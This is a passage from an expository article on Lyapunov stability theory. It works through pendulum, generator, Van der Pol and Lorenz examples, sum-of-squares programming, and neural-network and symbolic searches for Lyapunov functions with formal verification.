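For the pendulum, E consists of the states with x2 = 0. A trajectory that stays in E must also have x2' = −sin(x1) = 0, so M contains only equilibria. If K contains the hanging state and no other equilibrium, every trajectory in K converges to the hanging state.

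We now want the largest such K that the energy provides. V repeats every 2π in x1, so the set V < 2 consists of infinitely many separate pieces, one around each of the angles 0, ±2π, ±4π and so on. The piece around (0, 0) contains the states with

|x1| < π and |x2| < 2 cos(x1/2).

For any c below 2, the part of this piece with V ≤ c is closed and bounded, no trajectory leaves it, and (0, 0) is its only equilibrium. The whole piece therefore lies in the region of attraction. The argument does not extend to c = 2 because neighbouring pieces then touch at the upright positions, where V = 2.

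The larger ellipse that the Lyapunov equation gave, with x^T P x below 5.68, lies wholly inside this region.

One can avoid LaSalle's principle by finding a strictly decreasing function. Dahleh and colleagues give one for a pendulum with friction 1. With friction 0.5 it becomes

W = x2^2/2 + (0.5 x1 + x2)^2/2 + 2(1 − cos(x1)), with W' = −0.5 (x2^2 + x1 sin(x1)).

W' is negative for all |x1| < π except at the origin. The smallest value of W on the lines x1 = ±π is 4 + π^2/16, or about 4.617, so any lower level of W gives a region around the origin that lies between the lines.

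| Function and level | Area of the guaranteed region | Release from rest guaranteed to return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x^T P x below 2.34 (rounded bound) | 3.6 | up to 58 degrees |
| x^T P x below 5.68 (sharper bound) | 8.7 | up to 91 degrees |
| Energy V below 2 | 16 | any angle below 180 degrees |
| W below 4.617 | 17.9 | up to 151 degrees |

The regions from V and W overlap without either containing the other, and both belong to the region of attraction.

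The true region is larger. If the pendulum starts at the bottom with velocity v, its speed stays above 2 cos(x1/2) as long as V is above 2. Friction removes energy equal to half the speed per radian, so by the time the pendulum reaches angle θ, friction has removed at least 2 sin(θ/2), which is 2 at the top. If V starts below 4, it therefore falls below 2 before the pendulum reaches the top, and the trajectory is then in the region already found. Since V = v^2/2 at the bottom, every v below √8, about 2.83, leads back to the hanging state, whereas V < 2 covers only v below 2.

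The principle holds for continuous maps too, with V(F(x)) − V(x) in place of V'. *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2017) supplies a full proof, which its introduction finds oddly absent from the standard literature. Dahleh and colleagues have an example that needs it:

x1(t+1) = x2/(1 + x2^2), x2(t+1) = x1/(1 + x2^2),

where x1 and x2 on the right are the values at step t. With V = x1^2 + x2^2, one step divides V by (1 + x2^2)^2. V therefore falls unless x2 = 0. But a state (a, 0) goes to (0, a), and V falls on the next step if a is nonzero. No trajectory except the resting one can keep V constant, and every trajectory converges to the origin.

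### Sublevel sets that leave the region checked

W' is negative throughout the strip |x1| < π, but not every trajectory that starts in the strip leads to the hanging state at 0. At the start (3, 1), the pendulum is 0.14 radians short of upright and moving towards it, so it passes over the top about 0.15 time units later and comes to rest at 2π. W falls while the trajectory is in the strip, but this doesn't keep the trajectory there, because W is 7.6 at the start and the sublevel set W ≤ 7.6 extends beyond the strip into states where W' is positive.

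On an unbounded state space a trajectory can also escape through a sublevel set that has no far side. The slides from KTH use the function

V = x1^2/(1 + x1^2) + x2^2.

It is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, but the first term never reaches 1. For every c ≥ 1 the set V ≤ c contains the whole x1 axis. A standard system in which trajectories escape this way is

x1' = −6 x1/(1 + x1^2)^2 + 2 x2

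x2' = −2 (x1 + x2)/(1 + x1^2)^2.

Multiplying by the gradient, (2 x1/(1 + x1^2)^2, 2 x2), makes the mixed terms cancel and leaves

V' = −12 x1^2/(1 + x1^2)^4 − 4 x2^2/(1 + x1^2)^2,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Nevertheless, the trajectory from (4, 1) runs off to infinity. The rate at which x2 falls shrinks roughly like 1/x1^3 as x1 grows, and bounding the total loss shows that x2 never drops below 0.9. Hence x1 grows by more than 1.7 per time unit forever. V starts at 1.94 and falls all the way, but never gets below 1.8. The origin is still asymptotically stable, because the sets V ≤ c with c below 1 are bounded and the proof works inside them. Only the global claim fails.

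### A failed candidate is not evidence of instability

The theorem runs in one direction. If V' is positive somewhere, that V fails, and the equilibrium may be stable all the same. For the damped pendulum, the squared distance |x|^2 has the rate of change

2 x2 (x1 − sin(x1)) − x2^2,

which is positive at (1, 0.1), and at states as close to the hanging position as one likes. Yet the hanging position is exponentially stable. The energy fails in the same way for the simulation program, whose hanging state is exponentially stable at steps of 0.1.

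Even the failure of every candidate of a familiar kind proves nothing. Jongeneel (2026), in *Learning Morse Lyapunov functions through invertible neural networks*, studies the system

x1' = −s x1^3 + x2, x2' = −x1^3 − x2^3, with s > 0.

The function V = x1^4/4 + x2^2/2 gives V' = −s x1^6 − x2^4, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. But no positive definite quadratic function is a Lyapunov function for this system on any neighbourhood of the origin. A trajectory that starts at (0, d), with d tiny, is near (Td, d) at time T, so its distance from the origin has grown about T-fold. A positive definite quadratic function lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance, so its value must have risen if T is large enough and d is small enough for the approximation to hold until then.

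### Proving instability with Chetaev's theorem

To prove instability, one looks for a function that increases. Lyapunov gave two theorems of this kind, with conditions on a whole neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In 1934 Nikolai Chetaev showed that conditions on a region touching the equilibrium are enough. Bryuno states in *Chetaev function* that an equilibrium p is unstable if it lies on the boundary of a region G where V and V' are both positive, and V is zero on the part of the boundary near p.

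To see why, suppose a trajectory starts in G, as close to p as you like, at a state where V has some value v > 0. V rises along the trajectory, so the trajectory cannot leave G through the part of the boundary where V = 0. Inside a small fixed ball around p, the states of G with V ≥ v form a closed and bounded set, on which V' has a positive minimum. If the trajectory stayed in this set, V would grow without limit. But V is bounded on the ball, so the trajectory must leave the ball. The same ball works however close to p the trajectory starts, so p is unstable.

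Kellett's version of the theorem omits a requirement it needs, that V be positive at points arbitrarily close to p. Without this requirement, V = −|x − p|^2, which is positive nowhere, would meet the conditions vacuously, and the theorem would wrongly imply that every equilibrium is unstable.

For the upright pendulum, let u = x1 − π be the lean, so that u' = x2 and x2' = sin(u) − 0.5 x2. Take V = u x2, which is positive when the pendulum moves in the direction in which it already leans. Then

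V' = x2^2 − 0.5 u x2 + u sin(u).

For a fixed nonzero u, this quadratic in x2 is positive for every x2 if sin(u)/u is above 1/16, which holds for all leans up to 2.9 radians. So the upright position is unstable. Course notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) use the same product of position and velocity for the frictionless system x' = y, y' = x − x^3.

The method also works where the eigenvalues do not determine stability. For x' = x^3, the function V = x^2 has V' = 2x^4, which is positive away from the origin, so we can prove that the origin is unstable without solving the equation.

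Bof and colleagues give a discrete-time version in which V(F(x)) > V(x) wherever V > 0 near p. It settles the case of the frictionless pendulum simulated with steps of 0.1, where the first section relied on the approximation sin(x1) ≈ x1. With V = |x|^2 and no approximation, one step changes V by

0.2 x2 (x1 − sin(x1)) + 0.01 (x2^2 + sin(x1)^2).

This is positive whenever |x1| is below 0.7 and the state is not the origin, so the hanging position is unstable in the program.

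### Every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function

If no candidate works, one might wonder whether a Lyapunov function exists at all. For asymptotically stable equilibria it always does. José Luis Massera proved this in 1949 for continuously differentiable f by writing a function down. Let φ(t, x) be the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x, and take p to be the origin. Then

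V(x) = ∫ α(|φ(t, x)|) dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity,

is a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function for a suitable increasing function α with α(0) = 0. The integral for P in the previous section is the same construction for linear systems, and V falls for the same reason, here with V' = −α(|x|).

We choose α to make the integral finite when convergence is slow. For x' = −x^3, the trajectory starting at x has squared length 1/(1/x^2 + 2t) at time t. Its integral is infinite, so α(s) = s^2 fails. With α(s) = s^4, the integral is x^2/2, and V = x^2/2 does satisfy V' = −x^4.

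Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil then showed, in separate papers submitted in 1955, that f need only be continuous and that V can still be infinitely differentiable. Kurzweil also allows several trajectories from one starting state and takes the supremum of the integral over all of them. In the modern global form given by Jongeneel, an equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if and only if there is a smooth V that is zero only at that equilibrium, has closed and bounded sublevel sets, and strictly decreases along all other trajectories.

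Kellett points out that a merely stable equilibrium may have no Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone, even if the equations do not involve time. In Vinograd's system, every trajectory converges to the origin, but the origin is unstable. The origin therefore has no Lyapunov function of any kind, since one would prove it stable.

These existence proofs are of little direct help in finding V. Evaluating Massera's integral at a single state requires the whole trajectory from that state, and checking a region requires the trajectories from all its states. *Constructive Lyapunov Functions via Topology-Preserving Neural Networks* (2025) objects that Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid exactly this computation.

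In the exponentially stable case, the trajectories need not run forever. Bof and colleagues treat maps that satisfy |x(t)| ≤ k |x(0)| exp(−λt) near the origin, and define V(x) as the sum of |φ(t, x)|^2 over the first N steps, starting with t = 0. Moving one step along drops the first term and adds a new last one, so

V(F(x)) − V(x) = |φ(N, x)|^2 − |x|^2,

which is negative for x ≠ 0 once k^2 exp(−2λN) is below 1. For k = 2 and λ = 0.1, seven steps are enough. But choosing N this way requires k and λ, which describe the very convergence one set out to prove. One can still guess N, compute the sum, and treat it as a candidate whose decrease needs a separate proof.

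Kellett values the converse theorems partly because they set a standard for numerical methods. They guarantee that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function, so a method that finds none has missed one that exists. The function may not have a convenient form, however. Jongeneel cites globally asymptotically stable systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function, and others that have no convex one.

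## Finding a Lyapunov function and proving it valid

The existence theorems give no practical way to find a Lyapunov function, so one searches within a family of functions, starting with the one that takes the least work: physical energy, then quadratic forms, then polynomials, then neural networks or formulas that a computer assembles. Larger families contain more Lyapunov functions, but proving that a member decreases over a whole region takes more work. For neural networks, the proof limits the size of system one can handle more than the search does.

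### Energy and quadratic forms

If the equations come from mechanics or electrical engineering, the stored energy is the natural first candidate, and it often needs no computer. A standard model of two connected generators is

x1' = x2

x2' = −0.5 x2 − sin(x1 + π/3) + sin(π/3),

where x1 is the deviation of the angle between the two rotors from its operating value. This is a damped pendulum with a constant torque on it, and its energy is

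V = x2^2/2 + 1/2 − cos(x1 + π/3) − x1 sin(π/3), with V' = −0.5 x2^2.

The nearest other equilibrium is at x1 = π/3, where V is 0.093. By LaSalle's principle, every trajectory that starts in the connected part of the region V < 0.093 that contains the origin converges to the origin. This part includes states at rest with deviations between −0.54 and 1.04, but no states with a velocity above 0.43.

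Without a usable energy, one solves the Lyapunov equation for a quadratic form x^T P x. This needs the Jacobian and an exponentially stable equilibrium. To find out how far from the equilibrium the form keeps decreasing, write f(x) = A x + h(x) with the equilibrium at the origin, and let Dh be the Jacobian of h. Because h(0) = 0, the length of P h(x) is at most |x| times the largest norm of P Dh between the origin and x. With Q = I this gives

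V' ≤ −|x|^2 (1 − 2 max ‖P Dh‖),

so V decreases on any sublevel set where 2‖P Dh‖ stays below 1. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, apply this to an inverted pendulum under feedback control, a common benchmark:

x1' = x2, x2' = sin(x1) − x2 − (4.4142 x1 + 2.3163 x2).

Their solver confirmed within a millisecond that the inequality holds for all states, and one can also check this by hand. The only nonzero entry of Dh is cos(x1) − 1, which multiplies the second column of P, (0.146, 0.195). So 2‖P Dh‖ is at most 0.976, and the upright position is exponentially stable from every starting state. Researchers have competed to certify parts of this region with much more elaborate methods.

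### Sum-of-squares programming

When f is a polynomial and no quadratic form works, the next candidates for V are polynomials of higher degree. V' must be negative at infinitely many states, which can't be checked one at a time. But a polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and a computer can search for such a sum by solving for a matrix.

1. Choose the degree of V and leave its coefficients unknown.

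2. Compute −V' by substituting f. Each coefficient of −V' is then a linear expression in the unknowns.

3. List all monomials up to half the degree of −V' in a vector m, and write −V' = m^T G m with an unknown symmetric matrix G. Matching coefficients gives linear equations that connect G with the coefficients of V.

4. Require G to be *positive semidefinite*, which means that z^T G z ≥ 0 for every vector z. Such a matrix factors as L^T L, so −V' is |L m|^2, a sum of squares.

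5. Impose the same requirement on V minus a small positive multiple of |x|^2. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, point out that requiring only V itself to be a sum of squares would let V be zero away from the equilibrium.

The linear equations and the condition on G form a *semidefinite program*. This problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

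Take the system x1' = −x1 + 4 x2, x2' = −x1 − x2^3 from the previous section, with V = a x1^2 + 2b x1 x2 + c x2^2. Then

−V' = (2a + 2b) x1^2 + (2b + 2c − 8a) x1 x2 − 8b x2^2 + 2b x1 x2^3 + 2c x2^4.

Far from the origin, nothing can offset the x1 x2^3 term, so b = 0. Setting b = 0 removes the x2^2 term, so nothing can offset the x1 x2 term near the origin. Its coefficient must therefore be zero too, which gives c = 4a. The only candidates left are multiples of x1^2 + 4 x2^2, the function given without derivation in the previous section.

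A small extension of the sum-of-squares test can prove that V' ≤ 0 on the region where V ≤ c. Suppose s and −V' − s (c − V) are both sums of squares. Wherever V ≤ c, the product s (c − V) is at least zero, so −V' is also at least zero. If V and s are both unknown, their product makes the problem non-convex, so programs usually alternate between solving for V with s fixed and solving for s with V fixed.

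The size of the matrices limits this method. For a quartic V in n variables, the matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most 2, or (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 rows. That is 66 rows for 10 variables and 402,753 for 896 variables, and 896 is small for the state of a neural network. A symmetric matrix with 402,753 rows has 81 billion independent entries, which take up about 650 gigabytes at standard precision. The decrease condition needs an even larger matrix. If f is cubic, V' has degree 6, and the matrix has 286 rows for 10 variables and about 121 million for 896. Even small systems can take a long time to solve. Alfarano and colleagues ran a sum-of-squares program on random polynomial systems of two to five equations, and it took 935 seconds on average, with a cut-off at 2,400 seconds.

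Rounding error is another weakness. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) objects that these solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so a matrix that looks positive semidefinite may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Rounding the answer to fractions and checking it exactly can fix this. If f contains a sine, the usual approach is to replace it with a Taylor polynomial, but the proof then applies only to the approximate system unless one also bounds the error.

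### Stable systems with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Even unlimited computing power would not make sum-of-squares programming complete. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published the example

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x^2) + y^2 proves that the origin is globally asymptotically stable. Its derivative is V' = −2(s − s y + y^2), where s = x^2/(1 + x^2) lies between 0 and 1. For fixed s above 0, the bracket is a quadratic in y and is positive because its discriminant, s^2 − 4s, is negative. When s = 0, x is also 0 and the bracket is y^2, which is zero only at the origin.

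No polynomial V meets the global conditions for this system. The solution starting from (k, k) is y = k exp(−t), x = k exp(−t + k(1 − exp(−t))), and at time ln k it reaches the state (exp(k − 1), 1). From (10, 10), for example, x climbs to about 8,100 in 2.3 time units before it decays. If a polynomial V met the conditions, its starting value V(k, k) would grow no faster than some power of k. Along the line y = 1, V would be a polynomial in x that grows without limit, so its value at (exp(k − 1), 1) would grow at least as fast as exp(k). For large k, V would therefore rise between the two states, which the conditions forbid. The logarithm in the working V avoids this by growing slowly enough in x.

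Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, uses another example, from a 2026 paper by Liu and Fitzsimmons. Every term in it has degree 3:

x1' = 4 x1^3 − x1^2 x2 − 6 x1 x2^2 − x2^3

x2' = x1^3 + 4 x1^2 x2 + x1 x2^2 − 6 x2^3.

It too is globally asymptotically stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. In polar coordinates it becomes r' = r^3 (5 cos(2θ) − 1) and θ' = r^2. The state moves outward at some angles and inward at others, and over a full turn r shrinks by a factor of exp(2π), about 535. The exponential factor in V = r^2 exp(−5 sin(2θ)) cancels this oscillation, so V' = −2 r^2 V.

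Ahmadi proved in 2012 that deciding whether a system of cubic forms like this one is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from testing whether a polynomial is positive. Let p be a quartic form, meaning a polynomial whose terms all have degree 4, and consider the cubic system x' = −∇p(x). If p is positive away from the origin, then p is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is −|∇p|^2 and the identity x · ∇p = 4p shows that ∇p is zero only at the origin. Conversely, if the origin is asymptotically stable, p falls along every nearby trajectory towards p(0) = 0, so p is positive where the trajectory starts. A general stability test would therefore decide whether any quartic form is positive, which is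 NP-hard. The theorem concerns the worst cases as the number of variables grows, so it doesn't rule out solving particular systems, or all systems with two variables.

### Neural networks as candidates

Here, a neural network is a formula for V with many adjustable constants, called weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function, such as tanh, to every entry. With enough weights, the network can approximate any smooth function and its first derivatives on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. The dynamics f need not be polynomial.

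Abate and colleagues train the network on sample states. For each sample, they compute V and V' = ∇V · f and add to the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce,

L(V' + ε) + L(ε − V),

where ε is a small margin. L(p) equals p when p is positive and only a small fraction of p when it is negative. A violated condition therefore adds its full amount to the loss, and satisfying a condition with room to spare lowers the loss a little. Gradient descent adjusts the weights.

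A low loss on the samples does not prove that V meets the conditions at the states between them. Abate and colleagues therefore pass the trained V to a *satisfiability solver*, a program that either finds a state violating the conditions or proves that there is none. If it finds one, they add that state and some random neighbours to the samples and train again. They include the neighbours because training on isolated counterexamples tends to produce long runs of new ones close by. This loop is not guaranteed to end, but if it does, V meets the conditions on the whole region.

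They demonstrate the loop on x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, on a disc of radius 100. It stopped in the third round, after two counterexamples. The network had two hidden neurons that square their inputs, so the V that it produced is just a quadratic form. One can write such a form down directly. With V = x^2 + 2500 y^2, the inequality y − 1 ≤ y^2/4 gives

V' = 2 x^2 (y − 1) − 5000 y^2 ≤ y^2 (x^2/2 − 5000),

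which is negative on the disc whenever y is nonzero, and for y = 0 the rate is −2 x^2.

As with the pendulum, trajectories can still leave the disc. The one from (10, 10) does so on its way to 8,100. The largest sublevel set of this V inside the disc is an ellipse that extends 100 in the x direction but only 2 in the y direction. No other quadratic form that decreases on the disc has a sublevel set inside it that extends noticeably farther in y.

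### Zubov's equation and the whole region of attraction

A loss built from inequalities contains no information about where the region of attraction ends, so one has to choose a training region inside it in advance. V. I. Zubov's theorem replaces the inequalities with an equation whose solution determines the boundary.

Start from the integral that Massera used, V(x) = ∫ ω(φ(t, x)) dt from t = 0 to infinity, where φ(t, x) is the state at time t on the trajectory from x and ω is a positive cost such as |x|^2. For an exponentially stable equilibrium, this is finite inside the region of attraction, grows without limit towards the boundary, and is infinite outside. Now squash it into the range from 0 to 1 with W = 1 − exp(−αV), where α is a positive constant, and set W = 1 outside. Since V' = −ω, the chain rule gives *Zubov's equation*,

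∇W · f = −α ω (1 − W), with W(0) = 0.

The region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1.

For x' = −x + x^3 with ω = x^2 and α = 2, the solution of Zubov's equation is W = x^2, because 2x(−x + x^3) = −2x^2(1 − x^2). W reaches 1 at x = ±1, the ends of the region of attraction. If the cubic term has a coefficient of 1,000,000, as in an earlier example, W = 1,000,000 x^2 solves the equation with α = 2,000,000 and reaches 1 at x = ±0.001. Zubov's equation gives the exact interval for each system, even though both have the same Jacobian at the equilibrium.

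W rarely has a known formula, so Liu and colleagues train a network to approximate it. Their loss has three parts: the squared error in Zubov's equation at 300,000 random states, the squared error at the edge of the training region, and the squared difference from values of W computed by simulating trajectories. W is defined both inside and outside the region of attraction, so they no longer need to know that region beforehand. However, the training problem is non-convex and training is not guaranteed to find the best weights, so the result is again only a candidate.

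### Proving an inequality over a region of states

*Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2024) compares two solvers for checking candidates, Z3 and dReal. Z3 decides inequalities between polynomials exactly. dReal also accepts functions such as sine and tanh, but it can check candidates only on bounded regions. It allows a small tolerance, so it either proves a claim or returns a counterexample to a slightly stricter version of it.

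dReal uses *interval arithmetic*, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds every range outward, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the conclusion. Take x' = −x + x^3 again with V = x^2, so that V' = −2 x^2 + 2 x^4. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the first term lies between −0.5 and −0.32 and the second between 0.05 and 0.125. Their sum is therefore below −0.19 at every state in that range, and one calculation has covered infinitely many states. For x between 0.5 and 0.9 the same calculation gives an upper bound of about +0.81, although V' is negative throughout. The bound is loose because it combines the largest value of each term, and these occur at different x. The remedy is to cut the range in half and try again. Here four pieces are enough: 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.85, and 0.85 to 0.9.

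With several variables, the ranges become boxes. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10 billion for ten. Solvers divide only where they have to, but this growth is why the number of variables matters so much.

*Bound propagation*, the technique used in the program α,β-CROWN, is a faster alternative for neural networks. It computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output layer by layer, and it processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor.

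### Why the equilibrium needs separate treatment

V' is zero at the equilibrium and close to zero nearby, so the strict inequality has little or no margin there. In the example above, a box from −d to d gives an upper bound of 2d^4, which is positive however small d is. Halving the box always leaves a piece that contains the equilibrium. A solver with a tolerance can't confirm the inequality where V' is within that tolerance of zero, so it returns false counterexamples near the equilibrium.

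The counterexamples may be genuine for a trained network. If the network's gradient is wrong by a small amount η, V' is wrong by about η|f(x)|, which is proportional to |x| near an exponentially stable equilibrium. The margin by which V' should be negative shrinks faster, like |x|^2, so the error exceeds the margin close enough to the equilibrium. More training only shrinks the neighbourhood where this happens.

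Some neural methods leave out a small ball around the equilibrium. They then prove only that trajectories reach the ball, which is weaker than asymptotic stability. Liu and colleagues instead cover the ball with a quadratic form. The condition to check there is that 2‖P Dh‖ is at most a number slightly below 1, and this has a comfortable margin at the equilibrium because Dh is zero there. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, describe a program that carries out the whole sequence:

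1. Prove that some set x^T P x ≤ c is a region of attraction, using the bound on P Dh.

2. Enlarge c as far as the solver can prove that x^T P x decreases outside the first set.

3. Train W, and find a level c1 such that the set W ≤ c1 lies inside the enlarged set.

4. Find the largest c2 for which W decreases at every state with c1 ≤ W ≤ c2, and for which the set W ≤ c2 doesn't touch the edge of the region checked.

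Every trajectory that starts with W ≤ c2 then reaches the inner set and converges to the equilibrium.

The quadratic form requires exponential stability, which the cubic example above lacks, since its Jacobian at the origin is zero. Liu therefore builds the local behaviour into the network, using the candidate

H(x) = Vp(x) exp(N(x) − N(0)).

Here N is an ordinary network and Vp is a Lyapunov function for the leading terms of f alone. Vp is *homogeneous*, which means that multiplying x by r multiplies Vp by a fixed power of r. The exponential keeps H positive for all weights. Differentiating gives

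H' = exp(N(x) − N(0)) (Vp' + Vp ∇N · f).

Near the origin, the second term in the bracket is smaller than the first by a factor proportional to |x|, so H decreases there for any weights. The size of this region depends on the weights, and the solver still has to prove the decrease outside it. Liu represents Vp as a power of r times the exponential of a second small network that depends only on direction. The function r^2 exp(−5 sin(2θ)) has this form.

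### Certified regions and running times

Liu and colleagues published their paper on Zubov's equation in *Automatica* in 2025. They ran everything on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor and kept the networks small enough for dReal to check, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons in the two-dimensional cases. The Van der Pol system in the table is an oscillator run backwards in time: x1' = −x2, x2' = x1 − μ(1 − x1^2) x2. The oscillator's repeating motion becomes the boundary of the region of attraction. The sums of squares in the comparison have degree six.

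| System (two variables) | Share of the region of attraction certified, network | Same, sum of squares | Training | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 494 s | 973 s |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.1% | 70.9% | 502 s | 442 s |
| Two generators | 82.5% | 18.5% | 473 s | 3,375 s |

Sums of squares do almost as well on the mildest system. The large difference for the generators is partly because the polynomial method had to replace the sine with a Taylor expansion. In theory the level c2 could approach 1, but Liu and colleagues could verify only 0.90, 0.64 and 0.74, because small networks approximate W imperfectly and larger ones would take too long to verify.

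They also treated ten weakly coupled Van der Pol oscillators, with 20 variables in all. No solver could handle them all at once, so they trained a network for each oscillator and proved that the couplings were too weak to invalidate the individual certificates. Training took 7.6 hours and verification took 12.9. This approach requires a system that splits into small, loosely connected parts.

Liu's 2026 paper gives times for newer hardware and software. For the two generators, dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. For the cubic example with added terms of degree five and above, dReal took 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53. Both systems have two variables.

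Both papers also study a ten-variable system due to Lars Grüne, with linear damping and small quadratic couplings. In the 2025 paper, the network that was simple enough to verify certified a smaller region than a quadratic form did. Liu and colleagues also remark that the system is globally asymptotically stable. As they print it, it is not. The state

(−50, 25, −200, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 25, 50)

makes all ten rates of change zero, so it is a second equilibrium, and a trajectory that starts there stays there. Their certificates cover bounded regions that exclude this state, so the error doesn't affect them.

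In the 2026 paper, Liu trained a larger network on this system over the box where every variable lies between −40 and 40, which also excludes the second equilibrium. No solver could verify the result, so Liu tested about a million random states. Half of them lay in the proposed region, and V decreased at all of those. Liu calls this numerical evidence, not a certificate. The share of states in the region is also not its share of the box's volume, because Liu chose the states' distances from the centre uniformly. A box with half the side length would contain half of such a sample but one thousandth of the volume.

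### Searching for a formula

A neural network with hundreds of weights is hard to read, and the solvers that check whether it is a valid Lyapunov function work on bounded regions. If the function is a short formula instead, it can be checked by hand, sometimes for all states.

Alfarano and colleagues trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, to translate a system of equations into a Lyapunov function, with both written as strings of symbols. Training needs many solved examples, and few exist. So they worked backwards: they first chose a random V and then constructed systems for which it is a Lyapunov function. Any f of the form

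f = −(h1^2 ∂V/∂x1, ..., hn^2 ∂V/∂xn) + e, with e · ∇V = 0,

satisfies V' ≤ 0, whatever the functions h1 to hn are. For V = x1^2 + 4 x2^2, the choices h1^2 = 1/2, h2^2 = x2^2/8 and e = (4 x2, −x1) produce the system x1' = −x1 + 4 x2, x2' = −x1 − x2^3. They expanded and simplified the equations so that the network could not simply read V off.

Trained on a million polynomial systems of two to five equations, the network solved 99 per cent of new systems made in the same way, with one guess per system. With up to 50 guesses per system, it solved 73 per cent of randomly drawn systems that a sum-of-squares program had already solved. Adding 300 examples of this second kind, with a slightly weaker condition on V, to the training data raised this to 83 per cent with the same limit on guesses.

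The models were also tested on random polynomial systems with two to five equations, screened only to remove those with eigenvalues with positive real part. The best model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent for the sum-of-squares program and 2.1 per cent for the best existing neural tool. However, the neural tools search for local functions, and this test required global ones. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the maximum possible score is also unknown. The model took 14 seconds per system, including the check. It also rediscovered a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for the example of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo.

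For non-polynomial systems, the figure was 12.7 per cent. The checks for these systems were numerical or used dReal on a ball around the origin, so they do not prove the global claim.

Alfarano and colleagues also gave 25 first-year master's students three systems each and 30 minutes. The students solved 7 of 75, or 9.3 per cent, while the model solved 84 per cent of the collection those systems came from. The students' score is weak evidence of how expert mathematicians would do. The collection contained only systems that an existing sum-of-squares program could solve, so that program would have scored 100 per cent.

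Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, search for V systematically instead of guessing it. They represent a formula as a tree whose nodes hold variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. An optimisation program fills the nodes, subject to the conditions that V is large enough and falls along simulated trajectories. It uses *branch and bound*, which divides the possible formulas into groups and discards a group once a bound shows that it contains nothing better than the best found so far. Each time the program reaches a complete formula, a separate step checks V and V' over the whole region, and the search continues if the check fails. This check needs the system's equations, f. Without them, the search can still run on recorded trajectories, but its result remains unproved.

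For the system x1' = −x1 + 4 x2, x2' = −x1 − x2^3, the program took seconds to rule out all trees of up to seven nodes for the given data. With 15 nodes, it found 2 x1^2 + 8 x2^2 after 45 seconds and x1^2 + 4 x2^2 after 85 seconds. All the examples have two variables.

The failures show why the separate check matters. From five data points one time unit apart, the program returned (3 x1 + x2)(2 x1 + x2), which is negative at (1, −2.5). When Mitrai and Tang asked for the formula with the fewest nodes, they got x1^2 + 3.97 x2^2, with

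V' = −2 x1^2 + 0.06 x1 x2 − 7.94 x2^4.

V' is positive at some states arbitrarily close to the origin, but only where |x2| is below 0.0076. Those states make up about one part in 14 million of the square with x1 and x2 between −2 and 2, so a million random samples would probably miss them. V' is at most 6 × 10^−9 there, so a numerical check with a tolerance of one millionth would also accept the function.

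## Using Lyapunov functions on chaotic systems

The tests so far concern an equilibrium that nearby trajectories approach or at least stay near. In a *chaotic* system, the motion stays bounded but never settles or repeats, and nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average. A Lyapunov function can prove that such motion is bounded, but it cannot order the states that the motion passes through. The Lorenz equations illustrate both points, because changing one constant takes them from rest to chaos:

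x' = σ (y − x)

y' = r x − y − x z

z' = x y − b z

Edward Lorenz published these equations in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below. Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, y and z describe how the temperature varies across the layer, and r measures the heating. The other constants are σ = 10 and b = 8/3 throughout.

### Weak heating: every trajectory dies out

For r between 0 and 1, take V = x^2/σ + y^2 + z^2. Its rate of change is

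V' = 2x(y − x) + 2y(r x − y − x z) + 2z(x y − b z).

The two xyz terms cancel, and completing the square gives

V' = −2 (x − (1 + r) y/2)^2 − 2 (1 − (1 + r)^2/4) y^2 − 2b z^2.

For r below 1 the coefficient of y^2 is negative, so V falls everywhere except at the origin. V is also radially unbounded, so every trajectory converges to the origin and the fluid stops circulating. *Extension of Lorenz Unpredictability* (2015) uses the same function only for r below √2 − 1, about 0.41, but the completed square proves convergence for all r below 1.

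At r = 1 the y^2 term disappears, and V' is zero on the line where x = y and z = 0. On that line z' = x^2, so the only trajectory that stays on it is the fixed point at the origin. By LaSalle's principle, the origin still attracts every trajectory.

Above r = 1, the linearised equations at the origin have a positive eigenvalue, and two new equilibria appear at x = y = ±√(b(r − 1)), z = r − 1. These two are exponentially stable until r reaches about 24.74. At r = 28, the value Lorenz studied, they lie at (8.49, 8.49, 27) and (−8.49, −8.49, 27), and all three equilibria are unstable.

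### Strong heating: every trajectory stays bounded

At r = 28 no function can prove convergence to an equilibrium from all nearby states, since no equilibrium is stable. One can still prove that trajectories don't run off to infinity. Take

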